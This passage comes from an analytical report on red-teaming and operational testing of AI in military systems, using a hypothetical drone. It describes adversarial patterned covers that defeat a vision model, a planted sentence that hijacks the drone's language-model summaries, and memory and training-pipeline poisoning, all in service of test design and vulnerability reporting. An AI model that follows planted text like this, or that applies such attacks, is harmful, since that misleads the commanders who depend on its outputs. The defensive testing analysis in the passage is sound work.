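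### From records to an assurance case

A general deciding whether to field the drone won't read 40 records. An assurance case organises them into an argument, with a main claim at the top, narrower claims that support it, and evidence for each claim. British defence programmes have long used safety cases, which have the same form. The Department of Defense's manual comes close to requiring an assurance case when it tells testers to collect evidence and "develop the rationale for system performance across the full space" of operations.

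For the drone, the main claim might be that an enemy will rarely mislead the commander about vehicles on the road.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patterned covers alone rarely mislead him | On 100 passes, covers hid the column from the model 40 times, and the analyst caught 36 of them | Results at night and with a tired analyst |
| A planted sentence alone rarely misleads him | Drone-017 and its retest | More trials of the printed detections |
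| The two together rarely mislead him | None | The whole test |

The third row shows why the argument should be written down, since each record looks reassuring when read alone. The repair in Drone-017, which guards against the sentence, works only if the vision model has detected the column, and the covers prevent that on 40 percent of passes. An enemy who uses both attacks could leave the commander with a summary that omits the trucks and an empty list of detections beside it. The analyst might still see the column on the video, but in the earlier test he saw it and did not check the summary.

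The main argument against assurance cases is that people write them to get approval. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers it was meant to identify, partly because they assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. A programme can reduce this risk by having the red team write the column of missing evidence, since the team has no reason to make the case look finished.

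The case must also be kept up to date. Every piece of evidence refers to a hash, so when the contractor installs a new vision model, a program can mark each claim that depends on the old one.

### Sharing and secrecy

A record detailed enough for a tester to repeat an attack would also let an enemy copy it. The Department of War's manual requires programmes to keep deficiencies at the right classification level, and the joint reporting system has a classified version. But if all of Drone-017 is secret, some of the contractor's engineers may not be allowed to read about the flaw they have to fix. Staff on another programme that uses the same language model to sort maintenance requests may never learn of the flaw.

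Splitting the record would help. A short, widely available part could give the hash of the affected model, the class of attack, a rough severity and a contact. The planted sentence, the success rates and the mission effect would stay in the classified part. Other programmes could search for the hash without learning which system had failed. A fine-tuned model has a new hash, so the short part should also name the public model it came from, which the bill of materials should show. An enemy could still learn from the short part which model to study, so for some weapons that part may have to be secret too.

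A supplier may also want to keep a finding secret, for fear that a rival will quote it in the next competition or that a description of the attack will reveal how its model works. The contract can specify who sees the results, but the Pentagon should at least keep the right to warn other programmes that use the same model.

If a red team finds a sentence that hijacks a commercial model used by millions of people, telling the vendor could protect all of them, but it would also reveal what the Pentagon is testing. Some officials might prefer to keep the attack secret so that they can use it if an enemy adopts the same model. When the model also writes summaries for American commanders, the case for telling the vendor is probably stronger, because someone else may find the same sentence and use it.

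A programme should reuse attacks recorded by other programmes, but assess the risk to its own system separately. A sentence that fooled a drone's language model is worth trying on a maintenance system, but the fact that it misled a commander is weak evidence of the risk there.

### A proposed reporting programme

Congress may require the Pentagon to handle these findings centrally. The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in its subcommittee draft of May 2026, would require the Pentagon to set up one programme for reporting, tracking, analysing and repairing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, whether they arise in development, testing, procurement, fielding or use.

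An incident would include an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or materially degrades a mission. Near misses would also count. A vulnerability would be an exploitable weakness that could materially affect a mission or lead to unauthorised behaviour, among other things. The planted sentence would clearly expose a vulnerability. The resulting failure might also be an incident, because the definition includes failures in an "operationally representative environment", and a good test range is one.

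A designated official would receive the reports, put them into a standard form and decide whether each needs a response from the whole department, the programme or a local unit. If a report needs a department-wide response, the programme would need a written correction plan and proof that the plan's measures were in place before anyone continued to use the system. That would be close to a must-pass gate for AI already in service. But the draft requires proof only of the measures in the plan, "if any", so a plan without measures might satisfy it.

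The draft doesn't specify a report's fields or a severity scale, so the official would have to choose them. It requires a way to get logs, system data and model information quickly, which would help investigators repeat an attack. Congress would receive yearly reports from 2027 to 2031 on the number of cases, trends and any recommended changes to testing policy.

People who report in good faith, including contractors and subcontractors, would have some protection from retaliation. The law firm Wiley, in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), notes that it covers only action taken "on the basis of that report alone", which may be less than contractors hope for. Wiley also calls the definitions "incredibly broad" and suggests that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models with the government. The firm advises contractors, so it has reason to stress their burdens,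 but such broad definitions could be a problem for the Pentagon too. A chatbot that handles 100,000 requests a day and strays outside its limits once in every 10,000 would produce ten reportable incidents daily. A central collection of working attacks would also be an obvious target for spies.

The programme is not yet law, as far as public documents show. The committee approved the bill by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June, according to MeriTalk. The full House passed it on 22 July with the programme still included, by 219 to 206 according to MeriTalk and 216 to 212 according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed by 50 to 46 on 14 July, over the war with Iran and the bill's cost. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, still refers to the authorization act by its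 Senate bill number. If the two chambers do not agree on one text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the next Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, will have to start again.

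## One process or parallel tracks

The drone's assurance case has an empty row because nobody tested the patterned covers and the planted sentence together. The gap can be wider when separate organisations divide the testing. If a red team attacks the drone in clear weather and an operational test agency flies it in fog without attacks, nobody learns what happens when an enemy attacks in fog.

### Three arrangements

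A programme can do its security testing first. The red team attacks the drone, the contractor repairs what it can, and the operational test agency then flies the repaired version with a trained crew. The crew gets a safer product, but the agency knows about attacks only from a report on an earlier version.

With parallel tracks, the two teams work during the same months, each with its own aircraft, test plan and report. This saves time, and a delay on one track does not hold up the other. The general who approves fielding has to combine the two reports himself.

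In shared events, the teams plan one series of flights. The red team attacks on only some passes, and all the recordings and crew decisions go into a common store. Each team then analyses the data independently and signs its own report.

### What the Pentagon's manual prefers

The Department of War's cyber manual tells planners to use integrated testing "to the maximum extent possible". Integrated testing means planning and running events together so that all parties can independently analyse and report on the same data. The contractor and the government can test together, or the government's developmental and operational testers can each evaluate the same data. A team can also attack the system while others measure its ordinary performance, reliability or ability to exchange data with other systems.

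The drone most needs this last kind of event, which the manual calls concurrent cyber and non-cyber testing. Planners should consider safety and the effect on the other tests, use the findings of the mission-based risk assessment, and agree on rules of engagement for anything destructive. Contracts should require developers to assess cyber threats alongside their other evaluations, so combined testing can begin before the government receives the drone.

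When developmental, survivability and operational tests share an event, the teams must still write separate objectives for each, and the appropriate authorities must approve them. Cyber developmental testing does not replace survivability or operational testing, so a programme cannot complete all its testing in one combined week. Some security testing has to come first because the programme must verify its cyber fixes before operational testing.

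The manual's entry on concurrent testing does not mention AI or weather. A working group could satisfy it by probing the drone's radio network during a reliability test, without testing the drone on a truck with a patterned cover in fog.

### Two losses that do not add up

Suppose testers measure how often the drone's vision model detects a truck with and without a patterned cover, in clear air and in fog. The numbers below are invented.

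| | No attack | Patterned cover |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Fog | 0.80 | 0.35 |

With parallel tracks, the operational testers measure the effect of fog and the red team measures the effect of the cover. Fog lowers the detection rate by 0.10 and the cover lowers it by 0.15. If the general adds the two losses, he expects a rate of

0.90 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.65

when an enemy uses covers in fog. The actual rate is 0.35. If the mission requires at least 0.60, he will approve a drone that falls far short in those conditions, although neither report contains an error.

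Statisticians call the unexplained part of the change an interaction:

0.35 − 0.80 − 0.75 + 0.90 = −0.30.

Combining the losses differently would not have solved the problem. Multiplying the proportions that remain after each loss predicts a rate of 0.67, and working with odds, as statisticians often do for probabilities, predicts 0.57. Both predictions are much too high.

A toy detector shows how an interaction can arise. It reports a truck if its score is above zero, and a truck in clear air scores 0.8. Fog lowers the score by 0.5, and so does the cover. Either one alone leaves a score of 0.3, so the detector still finds the truck. Together they lower the score to −0.2, and it misses the truck. Testers who record only whether the detector found the truck cannot see how close the score has come to zero.

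An interaction can also favour the drone. Fog might blur the fine texture that a cover depends on, so that the model detects 78 percent of covered trucks in fog. Separate tracks would then overstate the danger. Testers cannot tell from the other three rates whether the interaction helps or hurts the drone.

Averaging over the weather would also mislead the general. If the road is foggy on a fifth of days, the model detects covered trucks 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 67 percent of the time on average. But an enemy can read a weather forecast and move his column in fog, when the model detects only 35 percent of covered trucks.

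### What the combined design costs

Testers need enough passes to distinguish an interaction from chance. With *n* independent passes in each of the four conditions, the standard error of the interaction is

√((0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.35 × 0.65)/*n*) = √(0.665/*n*).

With 25 passes per condition, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.32, which is larger than the interaction. The margin falls to 0.16 with 100 passes per condition. The teams need about 58 passes per condition, or 232 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting an interaction of this size. Detecting an interaction half as large would take roughly four times as many.

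Separate teams might fly as many passes as the combined design. If each team flies 58 passes in normal conditions and 58 with its own source of difficulty, the two teams also need 232 in total. Shared events replace the second set of normal passes with attacks in fog. If the separate teams shared their normal passes, they would need only 174, so the combined design would need a third more passes.

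The additional passes are harder to arrange because they need the aircraft, the red team and fog on the same morning. Army test officials cited in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) say that digital simulations let them vary the weather when they cannot do so on the range. The drone's testers could add fog to recorded images, look for bad combinations in those images, and book the range only to confirm the worst ones.

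If testers try every combination, each added condition doubles the number of passes. Adding night, jamming and a tired analyst gives five conditions that can each be present or absent. That makes 32 combinations, or 1,856 passes at 58 each. A standard statistical shortcut, the fractional factorial design, uses 16 chosen combinations. With 15 passes each, or 240 in all, testers could estimate the average interaction between every pair of conditions about as precisely as in the two-condition test.

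The shortcut assumes that interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. That may be reasonable for reliability testing, but an enemy will look for a combination that makes the system fail, and it could be one of the 16 that testers left out. The teams should add any combination that the risk assessment ranks as especially dangerous, even if it makes the design less tidy.

A planned comparison also requires the attack to stay the same from pass to pass, but a red team learns by changing it. The team can search for its best cover first, then keep that cover unchanged for the measured passes. It should search in both fog and clear air, because the best cover may differ. If it searches only in clear air, the model may do even worse than 0.35 against an enemy who designs covers for fog.

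### What late and separate testing has missed

Evidence on ordinary cyber attacks against weapons goes back further than evidence on attacks against AI. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reported that from 2012 to 2017, Pentagon testers routinely found mission-critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested. The testers took control of some systems with fairly simple tools. Programme officials believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. One test report found that a programme had fixed only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities identified in an earlier assessment. The operational test office's annual report for fiscal 2014 described significant vulnerabilities in nearly every programme that underwent cyber operational testing that year.

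These are good reasons to start security testing early and to check repairs. They are weaker evidence for shared events, because many of these programmes had given little thought to security under any arrangement.

GAO's 2025 audit reviewed testing policies and the documents of eight weapon programmes. It found that policies for the two acquisition pathways with the most spending still largely followed a linear approach, in which testing comes after design. Cyber testing is an exception, at least in policy, because every programme must repeat both developmental and operational cyber tests throughout a system's life. However, a programme can do this without ever combining the two kinds of test.

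The auditors say integrated testing can expose design faults earlier and may reduce the operational testing needed at the end. This is plausible, but they based it on policy reviews, interviews and the practices of leading companies, and did not measure whether integrated programmes found more faults.

The audit also describes how separate tracks can delay findings. Officials at the Air Force Test Center said that testers historically did not share findings until someone had signed the report. Suppose the drone's red team discovers in week 2 that its covers work best when the drone flies low, but signs its report in week 14. The operational team could spend those twelve weeks flying low without knowing that this makes the drone easier to deceive. The teams could fix this by sharing their data each evening, even if they never test on the same flight.

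Shared events would also require programmes to involve testers sooner. Officials from nearly half the programmes that GAO reviewed said they had not consulted the test community while writing their acquisition strategies. Navy test officials said many programmes choose to delay testing while they deal with other problems. In 2023, a Pentagon test official proposed an alternative, "Test and Evaluation as a Continuum", in which testing starts once someone identifies a mission need. At the time of GAO's audit, this approach was neither in policy nor in general use.

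The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) concluded that testing AI requires "radically deeper continuous technical integration" among designers, testers and users. It noted that testing a model within a larger system is much harder than testing it alone. It also found that nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the service chiefs had enough authority to change AI testing across the department, and recommended appointing a senior official to do so. Such an official could settle disagreements between the red team and the operational testers over a shared flight.

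The committee's conclusion is expert judgement, based partly on testimony from practitioners. It concerns cooperation throughout a system's life more than the timing of attacks, so a programme could follow the advice closely without ever attacking its AI during an operational test.

### Trials that combine attacks with a mission

DARPA's SABER programme on attacking battlefield AI is the closest thing to a trial of shared events. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), notes that the Pentagon has well-established procedures for operational cyber testing but not for operational AI security testing. It argues that most published attacks assume an attacker who has the model's parameters and full control over its inputs. Those results give an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve, and nobody knows how close a real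 enemy would come to it.

DARPA plans two nine-month exercises. In one, a government red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, the team tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. The team gets no passwords or model parameters in advance, and it may attack the training pipeline as well as the vehicle. Its attacks must work through the AI, so seizing control of the steering does not count.

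Each exercise has four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. The team uses only existing tools in the first, to set a baseline, and newly developed ones after that. DARPA scores the team with the formula

1/(*aP* + *bT* + *cC*).

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance when it is not attacked. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. DARPA wants the score to rise 10, 20 and finally 40 percent above the baseline.

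The score can rise without the attack becoming more harmful. Suppose the weights are equal, the system keeps 80 percent of its performance under attack, and *T* and *C* are both 0.65. If the team lowers both to 0.35, the score rises by 40 percent, though the attack does no more damage. This scoring is sensible for a programme that wants to build a fast and affordable red team, but a commander should ask for *P* separately.

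SABER will measure missions with and without attacks, which separate laboratory tests cannot do. However, the call treats weather and viewing angle mainly as difficulties for the attacker, not as conditions to vary systematically. The exercises may therefore not isolate interactions like the one in the fog example. They also focus on non-generative AI, which leaves out systems like the drone's language model.

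No results from the exercises appear to be public yet. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million SABER contract that includes field tests. DARPA scheduled the drone exercise to start in month 14 of 24, so its results are unlikely before 2027.

The United States and its allies have run at least one trial with a similar structure. In late 2023, Australia, Britain and the United States tested robotic vehicles in South Australia in a trial called TORVICE, under their AUKUS defence partnership. While the vehicles attempted missions, scientists subjected them to electronic warfare, lasers and navigation interference. The attacks seem to have targeted sensors and signals more than trained models. The trial shows that such an event is feasible, but the governments' announcement gives no success rates.

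For software, the Pentagon has looked for a single tool that does both jobs. In Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026), Peck describes a March request from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. The request asked for a "harness", software that could connect to any contractor's model and test it in a consistent way. The harness would have to run automated attacks and measure whether people working with AI achieve better mission outcomes than either people or AI alone. DefenseScoop (2026) adds that it would need to simulate operational stress and failing networks under conditions testers can reproduce.

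Such a harness could test the drone's language model for interactions. Suppose a planted report normally arrives with 30 genuine ones. If jamming blocks all but three of the genuine reports, the planted one makes up a quarter of what the model reads and could have far more influence. Testers could run clean and planted reports over good and bad networks, with an analyst alone, the AI alone and both together. That gives twelve combinations, but only the four with the AI alone can run unattended overnight. The request shows that officials want such combined testing, but not that a harness can do it well.

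### The case for keeping them apart

Attacks can distort performance data. If trucks had patterned covers on 30 of 100 passes that testers recorded as normal, the model's measured detection rate would be 85.5 percent instead of 90, and engineers might look for a fault that does not exist. An accurate log of every attack solves this problem, but attacks can still affect later tests. An analyst deceived on Monday will read Tuesday's summaries more carefully than usual, and a false note in the language model's memory could affect later flights.

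The Department of War's manual requires testers to measure the system's normal performance before they attack it. They may also search it for malicious code and signs of earlier intrusions. When an event includes both attackers and people helping the defenders, planners must keep the two groups' activities from interfering with each other. For the drone, the team could fly normal passes first, restore clean software every evening, and bring in new analysts for a few passes without attacks at the end.

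Safety is a firmer limit, because nobody should let a red team tamper with an aircraft's controls while it flies over soldiers. The manual assigns dangerous attacks to cyber ranges and lets planners split an event into parts, but they must still collect data that support an evaluation "as if the data were derived from a single, unified test event".

That is hard to achieve just by splitting up the tests. If the team attacks the vision model in the laboratory in clear air and then flies the drone in fog without attacks, it has not measured the effect of both together. At least one stage has to combine them. For example, the team could show foggy footage of covered trucks to the drone's real camera and computer while the aircraft is on the ground.

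The two teams may also have different clearances. DARPA expects some SABER work to be secret, and an ordinary drone crew might not be allowed to know how an attack works. The crew does not need to know, and it will react more realistically if it cannot tell which passes include an attack. A trusted agent can keep the schedule of attacks. But someone cleared for both sets of data has to combine them, and such people may be scarce. Qualified red teams are also in short supply, so a programme should avoid making one wait weeks for foggy weather.

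Independence is harder to protect. If two teams each have a 20 percent chance of missing a flaw and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that both miss it is 4 percent. If they share a plan and data, one bad assumption could mislead both, and that chance might be close to 20 percent. Separate objectives and reports stop one team from adopting the other's verdict, but a shared log that records trucks in the wrong place can still mislead both. The programme should therefore give the red team a few days outside the joint plan to attack whatever it chooses.

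Cost is a reason to test security early. GAO noted in 2018 that adding security late in development is harder and more expensive than designing it in. If a simple pattern fools the vision model, the contractor would much rather learn this in a laboratory than after the army has booked an aircraft, a crew and ten trucks. This is a good reason not to save every attack for one large event, but a shared event could still follow once the contractor has repaired the obvious weaknesses.

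### What the evidence supports at each stage

No published study appears to compare the three arrangements directly. A fair trial would give similar teams identical copies of a system with planted flaws, including some that appear only when an attack coincides with bad weather or a tired crew. Each team would get the same flying time and staff hours, and researchers would count the flaws found and the days taken. They would need several teams for each arrangement, or they might measure the teams' skill rather than the effect of the arrangement. Until someone runs such a trial, the case for any arrangement rests on audits, expert judgement and reasoning like that in the fog example.

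Testers can run security and performance tests on a model alone together in the laboratory, before operational testing begins. They can add fog to thousands of images and try each one with and without an adversarial pattern, and the extra combinations mostly add computing time. Laboratory attackers often have more access than an enemy would, so these results are better for finding and repairing weaknesses than for deciding whether to field the drone.

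The case for shared events is strongest once the system is integrated and the early repairs are done. Only a test of the complete drone with its crew can show whether fog, a patterned cover and a busy analyst together mislead the commander. The programme could keep most reliability flights free of attacks and use shared flights for the few combinations that the risk assessment ranks highest. Separate tracks could miss an interaction like the one in the fog example, but there is little public data on how often real military systems have interactions that large. If early shared flights find none, the programme would have good reason to fly fewer.

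For a fielded system that receives frequent updates, the programme can add ordinary performance tests to the automated attacks run on each new version, and include the combinations that caused problems before. Suppose an update lowers detection of covered trucks in fog from 35 to 20 percent and leaves the other three rates unchanged. Without that combination in the test suite, the new version would score the same as the old one. The National Academies committee likewise called for regression testing when a model is retrained in the field. The programme can then save shared flights for changes that software tests represent poorly, such as a new camera or a new mission.
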